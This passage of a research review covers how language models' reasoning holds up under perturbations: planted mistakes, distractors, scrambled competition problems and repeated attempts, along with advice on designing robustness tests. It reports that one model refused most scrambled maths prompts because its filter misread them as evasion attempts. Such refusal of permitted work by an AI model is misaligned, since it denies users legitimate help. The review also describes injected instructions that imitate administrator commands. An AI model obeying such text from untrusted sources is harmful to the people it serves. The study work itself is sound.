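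The results for different units are harder to interpret because the altered statements are often true. One altered solution correctly gave three hours as 10,800 seconds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 called this incorrect and went back to minutes. GPT-4o-mini answered another problem with 9,600 seconds, which equals the correct 160 minutes, but the question had asked for minutes. The researchers point out that other questions didn't specify a unit, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

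In Aravindan and Kejriwal's main example, the altered text includes the last step of the correct solution, so the model only has to repeat an answer that is already there. The extra remarks therefore also do not show that models can filter out irrelevant information, although Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that they do. Extra information in the question is a harder test, because the model has to decide which numbers to use without first being shown how.

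False claims about the author's opinion rarely misled the models, perhaps because many were absurd, such as the claim that three quarters of 4,000 is −8,528. But they could still cause errors indirectly. In one problem, someone does 30 squats on the first day and five more each day after that, which makes 45 on the fourth day. A false claim that 40 + 5 = 4 led Ministral 8B to reinterpret the problem as one where the daily increase itself grows by five, and it answered 60.

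Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters raises a model's robustness to wrong calculations by about 0.19, where robustness is accuracy with the mistake divided by accuracy without it. Their table clearly shows robustness rising with size, but the estimate is unreliable because they had to guess the size of most closed models, at between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, and the models also differ in training. Their markers of statistical significance are also puzzling, since Llama's 35-point loss has none while a 6-point loss has the strongest.

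### How reasoning models recover, and at what cost

*Fragile Thoughts* had models complete solutions they had not written themselves. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) instead interrupted open-weight reasoning models partway through their own chains of thought on maths, science and logic problems. The seven interventions included wrong facts, unrelated text, random characters and a paraphrase of the chain so far. The models generally recovered. Larger models did so more reliably, and early interruptions did more harm than later ones.

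Recovery made the reasoning chains longer. Random text and random characters often added more than 50% to the length, and sometimes more than 200%, not counting the inserted text. Wrong facts and unrelated continuations also lengthened the chains substantially. A developer who looked only at final answers would miss this increase, which matters when an outside tool, such as a search engine, inserts unreliable text into the chain.

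Paraphrasing had the opposite effect, which is surprising because a paraphrase contains no mistake. It shortened the chains by about 60% for most models and lowered their accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that the paraphrases removed many of the expressions of doubt that are common in the chains of reasoning models, so the models stopped too early. The other interventions prompted more doubt, and the models went back and checked. This explanation fits the pattern well, but a paraphrase may also change the style in other ways that affect a model that has learned to continue its own kind of text. Removing only the expressions of doubt would be a more direct test.

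Not all studies find that models recover well. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* reports that models could identify most unhelpful thoughts when asked to, but did much worse when the same thoughts were part of their own reasoning, where they tended to continue an irrelevant line of thought. Larger models had more trouble than smaller ones with short irrelevant thoughts, even when instructed to re-evaluate their reasoning, which contradicts the finding that robustness improves with size. The conflict may have more to do with how the text enters the chain and how much correct work comes before it, since a model that has only just started has little of its own reasoning to return to. The kind of inserted text cannot easily explain the conflict, because both sets of experiments included irrelevant thoughts or continuations.

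Recognising a mistake is not enough for a model to recover from it. A model may correctly judge that a line of thought is unhelpful when asked, yet still follow it when writing the next sentence. Next-token training is a plausible cause of this, and of the effect of planted errors that Sinha and colleagues found, although recent reasoning models resisted that effect.

### Right answers after wrong steps

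All of these tests count a response as a success if the final answer is right. MATCHA, the method in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), searches for inputs on which this is misleading, because the answer stays right while the written reasoning goes wrong. It uses two kinds of change. One edits the tokens of the question. The other shifts the vectors that stand for them, which no typed text could do in quite the same way. The errors it produced fall into four groups:

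| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | The model writes that 20/3 = 5 |
| Wrong reasoning | The model gives someone's total running time as 4.5 hours instead of 6 |
| Wrong information | The model replaces "Sophist" with "Sophocles" |
| Unrelated information | The model begins with 15 trees in a grove, which the question doesn't mention |

In each case the model still gave the correct answer. A chain that contains such a step can't be a full account of how the model reached its result. The model may have worked out the answer within its layers, remembered it, or made another mistake that cancelled the first. The mention of a grove suggests that familiar text influenced the model, since one of the worked examples that Wei and colleagues used to introduce chain-of-thought prompting opens with a sentence about 15 trees in a grove. Pruthi and colleagues had seen the same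 mismatch in small transformers.

These examples show that a model's answer can fail to follow from its reasoning, but searching for such cases doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Experiments that remove reasoning steps give a better idea. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, on open-weight reasoning models and benchmark maths questions. Between 30% and 60% of the models' thinking steps had minimal causal effect on their answers.

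This can be consistent with He and colleagues' finding that erasing the whole chain lowered accuracy sharply, if a chain contains many steps the model could do without and some it needs. Long chains often repeat or check a result, so removing one copy changes nothing. An error in a step the model doesn't use also does no harm, which makes the results on inserted mistakes harder to interpret. A model that gets the right answer after a planted error may have corrected it, started again, or never depended on that step. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to read what the model writes next, or swap the reasoning between questions as Chen and colleagues did.

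### Training models to resist

The simplest defence against triggers is to tell the model to ignore unrelated statements. In the experiments that Weights & Biases describes, this reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Fine-tuning on problems with triggers made some models more robust to those triggers, but new triggers still caused failures. Those models had apparently learned to ignore particular sentences rather than to work out which information a problem needs.

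Training can also target the reasoning. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite AdvChain, which fine-tunes models on corrupted chains of thought so that early errors are less likely to grow, and report that it improves robustness. AdvChain is mainly meant to keep reasoning models safe, so the improvement may not carry over to arithmetic.

Such training could go too far, as it did with Tramèr and colleagues' image classifiers, and teach a language model to disregard any sentence that looks out of place. If the problem about Kim's store ended with a statement that she puts 20% of her profit into savings and pays for the store with the rest, the correct answer would be $4,625, but a model that had learned to skip advice about saving would still output $4,000.

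## Tests of noise, format and repetition on current models

Most experiments with triggers, typos and planted mistakes used small models or models that developers have since replaced. Three benchmarks from 2026 cover a wider range of changes, and two of them include the strongest models available at the time. In the 2024 GSM-Symbolic experiments, adding one irrelevant clause lowered the accuracy of all 25 models. The best models of 2026 can handle much heavier changes to the text, but they still make occasional mistakes on very easy questions.

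### Scrambled competition problems

For *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, which appeared in April 2026, researchers in Toronto took problems from AIME, a demanding American maths competition for school students, and changed the text in 13 fixed ways. None of the changes affects the numbers or the answer, and a short program can undo each one. For all but the simplest change, the prompt explains the rule in plain English, and the model has to restore the problem before solving it. The table shows what some of the changes would do to the words "Readers borrow 15 books":

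| Group | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Double negations, opposites with a key, labels with a key | Readers borrow not not 15 books |
| Interleaving | Two problems mixed line by line, word by word or symbol by symbol | Readers A borrow train 15 leaves books Paris |
| Reversal | Sentences, words, or the letters within each word | sredaeR worrob 51 skoob |
| Grid | Zigzag, the edge of a rectangle, winding rows, winding columns | Readers / 1 worrob / 5 books |

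GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Losses were much larger among the five open-weight models. Qwen3-30B lost 47%, and the worst result was about 54%. (These figures are probably shares of each model's original score, because some of the losses on single changes reach 100%.)

All the models handled the substitutions fairly well. The open-weight models had most trouble with changes that rearrange the text or break words into separate letters, and some solved nothing when the letters of two problems alternated. A transformer receives tokens, so it has no direct access to the letters it must rearrange. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text wound along rows, but 65% when it wound up and down columns. Qwen3's score fell from 16% to about 1%. In the column layout, neighbouring letters of the original are far apart in the sequence of tokens.

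The researchers conclude that the reasoning of open-weight models is overfitted to ordinary text. The test doesn't really establish this, because a model that can't restore the problem fails before it reaches the mathematics. Scoring the restored text separately from the answer would distinguish failures of restoration from failures of reasoning. The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have caused some of the failures. On the rectangle layout, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got none of the answers right, so many of its responses probably reached the limit.

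The good results may also be inflated, because both sets of AIME problems were public before these versions of GPT and Gemini came out. A model might identify a problem from half-restored text and reproduce a memorised solution, which would make it look better at decoding than it is.

Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer the vast majority of prompts that involved rearranging symbols. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. A refusal is as unhelpful to a user as a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the model can't decode the text or solve the problem.

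### Several problems in one response

The same researchers also tested models on unscrambled problems, where difficulty decoding the text could not explain errors. They put several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, asked the model to solve them all, and scored only the last one. All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. The closed models were less affected, although the researchers tested them only on single problems and sets of four.

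They attribute the decline to attention spreading over the solutions that the model has already written. To measure this in three of the open-weight models, they added up the attention weights that fell on each part of the text while the model worked on the last of four problems. For a region $R$ of the text and a given layer, the average share is

$$\mu_R=\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\in R}A^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

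where $A^{(h)}_{t,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when processing token $t$ of the last problem, $H$ is the number of heads and $T$ the number of such tokens. In the middle and late layers, between 10% and 16.5% of the attention went to the three earlier problems and their solutions.

That share is smaller than it sounds, because a model that spread its attention evenly over four equally long solutions would give at least 75% to the earlier ones. The models therefore ignored most of the old text. The attention they still gave it could have lowered accuracy, but the researchers did not compare the shares for right and wrong answers, so this link is a conjecture. Accuracy may also fall because a model puts less work into each problem when it has four to solve, or because it runs out of tokens, which this test again counts as a failure. Sinha and colleagues also found that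 accuracy falls as a text grows, and falls further if the earlier part contains mistakes.

The researchers suggest that models periodically summarise their results and discard the working, a remedy that doesn't depend on which explanation is right. The system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks did something similar by treating each move as a separate task. How finely to divide a problem remains an open question, because each summary uses tokens and may omit something the model needs later.

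### The same change at five strengths

To show how much noise a model can take, a test has to vary the strength of each change. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used a language model to alter the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at five levels of strength. Automatic checks, some using language models, rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 altered problems.

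For five of the seven kinds of change, the level depends on how much of the text is different:

$$m=1-\frac{2M}{N}$$

Here $M$ is the number of matching characters and $N$ is the combined length of the two texts. Suppose somebody adds a 40-character sentence to a 110-character problem. All the original characters still match, so $M=110$ and $N=110+150=260$, and the change scores $1-220/260\approx0.15$.

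The main result for each model is its collapse point, the lowest level $k$ at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the unaltered problems:

$$\text{CP}=\min\{k:\text{acc}(L_k)<0.8\times\text{acc}(L_0)\}$$

Although the paper dates from August 2026, the four models are older: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. A dash means that the model never collapsed:

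| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Misspellings and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding with inessential detail | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Question with no answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| *Accuracy on unaltered problems* | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |

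The two stronger models handled every change that left the task the same. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, which agrees with its poor result on the irrelevant clauses in GSM-Symbolic. Irrelevant text could still mislead o4-mini, because the levels measure the amount of added text, not how misleading it is. A short remark about five small kiwis may lower accuracy more than a paragraph about the weather.

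Collapse points are also hard to compare between models because the threshold for collapse differs. An accuracy of 65% counts as a collapse for o4-mini, whose threshold is 78%, but not for Phi-4-mini, whose threshold is 58%. A weak model can therefore have few collapses in the table because its accuracy was low to begin with.

Golsefid therefore reports a second measure, stability, which gives more weight to the heavier changes. With $c_i=1$ for a correct answer and $c_i=0$ for a wrong one, it is

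$$\text{Stability}=\frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

A model that answers correctly after a change of size 0.1 but fails after one of size 0.4 has 50% accuracy and 20% stability. When problems were padded with extra text, GPT-4o-mini's stability was 65%, well below its normal accuracy. Phi-4-mini's was 78%, slightly above its normal accuracy, even though padding should hardly make a problem easier. Differences of about five points are probably not meaningful here.

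### Conflicting instructions and impossible questions

All four models became less stable when Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the problem. At level 1 the instructions are mild suggestions, and at level 2 they hint at the wrong operation, much like the false hint in CatAttack. At level 3 they tell the model to ignore something, and at levels 4 and 5 they imitate commands from the system or an administrator. The stability of o4-mini was 87% on these problems, compared with about 97% on paraphrases, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash was 74%, compared with about 92%.

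It is debatable whether this is a failure of reasoning. Only the answer to the original problem counts as correct, but the conflicting text is in the same message, and a person who writes "disregard that" usually means it. A model that obeys may have understood both the arithmetic and the instruction. The result matters more when part of a prompt comes from a source whose instructions the model shouldn't follow, such as a web page.

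The questions with no answer test for underreaction, since the right response changes from a number to an objection. Golsefid's five levels are really five kinds of question here, so "collapse at level 3" does not mean that a model withstood two milder doses. The share of questions on which the models recognised the problem varied enormously:

| Why the question has no answer | Range across the four models |
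|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It cites invented evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| It refers to something that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8%, except for Phi-4-mini with 47% |

In the library problem, an impossible premise might be that readers borrow 55 of the 40 books. Three of the four models nearly always did the calculation anyway. The prompt asked for a numerical answer in a fixed format, which presumably encouraged this. But the models still objected to missing information under the same prompt, so the format can't be the whole explanation. A model that only carries out the steps can't finish the calculation if a number is missing, but it can subtract 55 from 40 without detecting that the premise is impossible.

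Phi-4-mini's lead on impossible premises is odd because it was the weakest at ordinary arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini graded all these responses, although it had itself missed more than 90% of the impossible premises. Golsefid acknowledges that nobody has checked its grades against human ones.

Impossible premises also distort the overall results. Averaged over all seven kinds of change, o4-mini's accuracy drops from 98% on the unaltered problems to 65% at level 5, largely because that level includes the impossible questions. Heavy noise did not cause a sudden breakdown, since the table of collapse points shows that o4-mini did not collapse at level 5 of any kind of rewording, noise or padding.

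### Easy questions and repeated attempts

The most recent of the three benchmarks, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has much easier questions, many of them about pictures. A team at Google wrote its 544 prompts in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a family as an original prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One prompt shows some coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word. Google has published only 112 of the prompts, so that developers can't train their models on the rest.

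Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general. The five models date from the first half of 2026, so the test is somewhat fairer to newer models, whose failures were not used to select the questions.

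Benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Kelly and colleagues compare it with pass^k, the chance that all $k$ are right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k$$

For a single attempt the two are the same, but they move apart quickly:

| Accuracy per attempt | At least one of 4 right | All 4 right | All 16 right |
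|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 98% | practically 100% | 92% | 72% |
| 99.5% | practically 100% | 98% | 92% |

The strictest score in the benchmark requires four right answers to each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 in all. The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the strict score. Faisal gives strict scores of 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while the weakest model scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so small differences in rank mean little.

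### Where the errors fall

The models did better than their single-attempt scores would suggest, although news coverage presented the strict scores as a sign of how unreliable they are. If attempts were independent, a model with 98% accuracy would get all 16 right in 72% of families, and one with 96% accuracy in only 52%. The top five actually scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so their errors must cluster on particular prompts or families.

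For example, suppose a model is perfect on 92% of the families and always gets one of the four prompts wrong in each of the others. It then fails a quarter of the attempts in 8% of the families, or 2% of all attempts. Its scores would be 98% and 92%, very close to Astra's. Other patterns would fit too, such as a few families in which the model fails on all four prompts about a quarter of the time.

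Voting among repeated answers, as in the million-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi, removes most independent mistakes but not one that the model makes every time. But a recurring mistake is easier for developers to find in testing and study than one that happens once in fifty attempts on any prompt.

Kelly and colleagues also ask whether models fail because they lack an ability or because they don't use it consistently. The top five models solved every family at least once, which seems to favour inconsistency. But this is weak evidence for any one prompt, because a model guessing between two answers would be right at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time.

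Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Faisal breaks these down further, with 31% of all errors concerning positions, directions or paths and 23% being miscounts. Longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. That makes sense if the mistake comes at the start, because further steps can't recover a detail that the network failed to extract from the image. These results show brittleness, but most of it comes from misreading images rather than from failing to combine reasoning steps. The neon sign question requires several steps (find each word, count to the third letter, name its colour), but a model could plan all of them correctly and still misread the sign.

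People averaged 90.8% accuracy on the original prompts, lower than the best models on single attempts, even though the benchmark includes only prompts that at least three of four human raters answered correctly. There is no human equivalent of the strict score, because each rater attempted a prompt only once. Raising 90.8% to the 16th power would give 21%, but that would be unfair to people for the same reason it is unfair to the models.

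Human errors cluster as well. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people completed short everyday scenarios and later saw the same ones again. Getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong the second time by 3.84, after controlling for the question's difficulty and the person's ability. Both people and language models could say that soup on the stove gets warmer, but this poorly predicted how they answered about soup on the table. Inconsistency between near-identical problems is therefore not enough to show that a model reasons differently from people.

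### Hard problems solved once, easy ones solved every time

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) applies the same contrast to rewordings. It defines best-case accuracy as the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one version, reliable accuracy as the share it gets right in every version, and the reliability gap as the difference between them. Adding a version can widen the gap but never narrow it, because it cannot lower best-case accuracy or raise reliable accuracy. Two studies that use different numbers of versions can therefore report very different gaps for the same model.

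Much of the apparent conflict between AI's successes and failures comes from comparing its best case with its worst. Kelly and colleagues contrast their easy questions with formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem (about the equations of fluid flow) and a reported formalisation, in the proof checker Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis (about the distribution of prime numbers). A system searching for a proof has to succeed only once. If it had a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 500 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one, and the checker would reject the failures. The same system would be useless for any task where the first answer has to be right and nobody can check it.

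AI-written proofs of open problems are nevertheless strong evidence of generalisation. Contamination can't explain them, because there was no solution to memorise. A long proof also has to combine many steps in an order that no training text contained, and the checker rejects it if even one step is invalid. Combining steps in this way requires compositional generalisation, even if each step is familiar. But a proof doesn't show how often the system fails on comparable problems, or how much the result depended on long searches and outside tools.

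ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptation to new problems more directly. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one. Either result shows that the scores of early 2026 did not reflect a fixed limit on what such systems can do with unfamiliar rules. The 30-point difference between the setups also shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. Developers knew the format by then, so some of the rise may come from training on similar games, which would be a narrower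 kind of generalisation.

Success at new problems and consistency on easy ones seem only loosely related. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, ahead of Astra, but it trailed Astra by almost 19 points on the strict score of *Humanity’s First Exam*. Mowshowitz finds that Astra, the most consistent model on that exam, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but none of these benchmarks measures that ability, because every question in them states its task.

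## How to design a robustness test and interpret its result

Many of the falls in accuracy described so far could have dull explanations, such as longer texts, larger numbers or extra chances to fail. Researchers can rule out most of these if they plan for them before they collect any answers. Suppose a team wants to know whether an irrelevant number in a word problem makes models miscalculate. It could write several hundred new problems, each in four versions. For the library problem (a shelf holds 40 books, readers borrow 15 and return 6), the versions might be:

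| Version | Sentence added after the first one | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 31 |
| Neutral | Some of the library's chairs are red. | 31 |
| Distractor | Nine of the library's chairs are red. | 31 |
| Relevant | Staff then remove nine of the books. | 22 |

The main result is the difference in accuracy between the neutral and distractor versions, whose added sentences differ by one word. If accuracy is lower on the neutral version than on the plain one, extra text reduces accuracy even without a number in it. The relevant version detects models that have learned to skip added sentences. A model that subtracts every extra number will answer 22 to both the distractor and relevant versions and be right only on the relevant one, whereas a model that makes random slips will give varied wrong answers.

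*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) used a similar design to test 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems. Each problem appeared with and without an irrelevant passage, and each model answered each version five times. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. However, the experiment had no neutral version, and the passages added about 37 words to problems of about 226, so part of the loss may come from the added length.

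### Writing and checking the problems

The team should first check that each edit preserves the answer. Several people who have not seen the answer key should solve every version, and the team should drop or rewrite any problem on which these solvers disagree. This would probably have caught the GSM-Symbolic question about loaves that someone "plans to donate".

Even careful researchers miss valid answers to their own test questions. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per question, but found that some questions had other valid answers. Accepting these raised people's accuracy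 on the genuine riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. One altered riddle asks for a number that stays the same when it is added to itself and divided by two. Any number works, including zero, which is the answer to the original riddle, so a model could answer correctly from memory alone.

The control sentence should match the distractor in topic as well as length. *System 2 Attention*, a 2023 paper, found that irrelevant sentences on the same topic as a maths problem did more harm than random ones. *DAGGER* (2026) compared several kinds of distractor and found that numbers about related people or objects caused the most errors, although the ranges overlapped widely. A test that uses only red chairs therefore gives little evidence about other distractors, so the team should include several kinds and report the results for each separately.

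Difficulty is easy to match in this design because the plain, neutral and distractor versions require the same calculation. Matching difficulty takes more care when variants use new numbers, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. A test of new combinations must also account for the fact that two different sequences of steps can compute the same function.

The problems should also be neither too easy nor too hard. In Akimitsu's experiment, about a fifth of the model-problem pairs had no correct answers in ten attempts even without the irrelevant passage, so adding it could not lower their scores. Leaving these pairs out raised the average loss from 12.6 to 17.1 points. But choosing pairs by their success on the plain version favours lucky ones, which would tend to do worse if tested again, with or without the passage. It is safer to choose problems using a separate round of attempts that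 doesn't count towards the result.

New problems protect against contamination only while they stay private. Akimitsu published the design and the results but not the problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues instead generate problems from graphs of the reasoning steps (*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*), so a program can supply new ones with precisely placed distractors. Training on strong distractors improved their models' results even on problems unlike the training data. This helps users, but a developer who trains on a public generator may make its models look more robust on that generator's problems than they are elsewhere.

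If a test has to use old problems, the team can measure how well models remember them. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

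### Collecting and scoring the answers

People should get the same problems and instructions as the model, but they can't be tested in quite the same way. A person may remember one version of a problem when answering another, whereas a model tested in separate conversations doesn't. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, reduced this difficulty by giving pupils the matching problems about a week apart, in slightly different stories. People also get tired, and their effort depends on what they stand to gain. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human scores on visual puzzles, warns that its averages describe how internet workers typically perform at a given rate of pay. Different pay, time pressure or participants might have produced different scores.

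Each model should attempt every version several times, at the settings its users will have. Akimitsu made five attempts at temperature zero, while Fascendini and colleagues made ten at the default temperature, which better shows how much answers vary in ordinary use. Repeating the neutral version is as important as repeating the distractor version, because it shows how often a model's answer changes without the distractor. With repeated attempts, the team can also report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are right.

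The team also has to decide in advance how to score refusals and answers that hit the length limit. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to each version:

| Version | Right | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Distractor | 850 | 80 | 70 |

If cut-off answers count as wrong, the distractor lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%. If the team leaves them out, accuracy rises slightly, from 90.9% to 91.4%. The distractor has made the model write more, and the team can find out whether it also made the model reason worse only by raising the length limit. Reporting right, wrong, refused and cut-off answers separately shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from each kind of failure. (Akimitsu left out 198 of 45,600 planned answers, which were spread evenly over the conditions and too few to matter.) A refusal is a failure on the problems above, but it would be the right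 response to a question that has no answer.

### Why variants of one problem are not independent evidence

A team can easily turn 100 templates into 5,000 problems by using a program to fill in new names and numbers. The extra problems provide much less evidence than the same number of independent problems would, because a model that misreads one template will probably get most of its variants wrong.

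Suppose a test has $n$ templates with $m$ variants each, a single answer has variance $\sigma^2$, and two answers from the same template have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average score is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The first factor is the variance for independent answers. The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of answers by it gives the equivalent number of independent answers. With 50 variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1+49\times0.5=25.5$, so 5,000 answers are as informative as about 196 independent ones. For a model that is right half the time, a correlation of 0.5 means that after solving one variant it has a 75% chance of solving another from the same template.

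At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, whereas a calculation that treats the answers as independent would give 0.6. More variants hardly help, but more templates do:

| Templates | Variants of each | Answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,667 |
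| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

At this correlation, 100 templates would give no more information than 200 independent answers, even with unlimited variants of each. Variants are still useful for testing whether a model is consistent on one kind of problem.

These figures apply to a single average score. When the same problems appear with and without a distractor, each problem's difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The remaining uncertainty arises because a distractor may do great harm on some problems and none on others. In Akimitsu's data, the standard error of the loss would be about 0.5 points if all 45,402 scored answers were independent. Allowing for answers that share a problem or a model raises it to 2.7 points, as if there were only about 1,300 independent answers. The loss of 12.3 points could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 18.

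### Average and worst cases, absolute and relative losses

An average-case claim is about a typical distractor, while a worst-case claim is about the most harmful one that somebody can find. A worst-case claim needs a control with as many attempts using neutral sentences as using distractors, because more attempts make at least one failure more likely. CatAttack's headline figure lacked such a control. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time with a neutral sentence and 3% with a distractor, and that attempts are independent. Over ten attempts per problem, each with a different distractor, it will fail at least once on about 26% of problems. With ten neutral sentences instead, it will still do so on about 18%.

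Researchers can also make the same loss look large or small by choosing how to express it. If a model's error rate goes from 1% to 2%, it has lost one percentage point of accuracy and twice as many of its answers are wrong. The choice can even reverse a comparison between models. Akimitsu sorted the models by whether they produce a separate stream of reasoning before answering:

| Models | Accuracy without / with the passage | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Error rate multiplied by |
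|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that reason by default | 66.5% / 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% | 1.34 |
| 16 that can reason but don't by default | 54.9% / 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% | 1.28 |
| 5 with no reasoning mode | 44.3% / 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% | 1.25 |

Akimitsu compared the percentage points of accuracy lost, found no significant difference, and concluded that reasoning ability gives no protection. The reasoning models did much better than the others when measured by the share of correct answers lost, but worst when measured by the relative increase in errors. All three measures are valid, but a general claim about protection shouldn't depend on which one a researcher chose. The three groups also differ in much besides their reasoning mode. Publishing accuracy before and after the adversarial change lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

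### How much the prompt format matters

The format of a prompt can change a score by more than the effect under study. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts with a few worked examples, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task differed by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so comparing models in one fixed format may favour one of them by accident.

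Newer results are mixed. Długosz and colleagues cite 2025 work in which changing only the letter case or a separator drastically altered outputs, and 2026 studies in which strict answer-format rules made models fail completely. However, none of the four models that Golsefid tested in 2026 collapsed when only the layout changed. A figure of 76 points would be a poor guide to current models, but the prompt's wording still affects results. When Akimitsu added the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." to the prompt, accuracy rose by 6.2 points, half as much as the irrelevant passage lowered it.

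A robustness test should run every version in several formats and check whether the loss in score persists, because scores will change with the format. Akimitsu's loss was about the same with and without the request for an explanation, but most of the significant losses in the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic did not persist in other formats.

### Whether brittleness shows an absence of reasoning

A well-designed test can establish that an irrelevant number causes errors, but researchers disagree about what follows. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus treats such failures as a core flaw of deep learning that huge investment has not repaired, and urges developers to look for alternatives to language models. His evidence is Song and colleagues' survey of reasoning failures. They trace some failures to the transformer's architecture and training,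 but classify others as weaknesses in particular domains or inconsistency under small changes. They also state that they don't aim to settle whether models reason as people do. And a catalogue of failures doesn't show how often they happen or whether newer models still have them.

People can reason, yet irrelevant changes affect their answers too, so brittleness alone doesn't show that a model can't reason. *Word problems*, a review of research on students, reports that irrelevant information lowers their accuracy because they believe they should use every number. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave much the same explanation for language models. Adults have a related difficulty. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* reports that even adults have to suppress an urge to add when they read "more" in a problem that requires subtraction, such as finding how many marbles John has if Bill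 has 20, five more than John.

AI's successes on open problems are also evidence against the argument. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. These successes are still consistent with a weaker version of the argument, that models can reason but often rely on shortcuts when a problem looks familiar.

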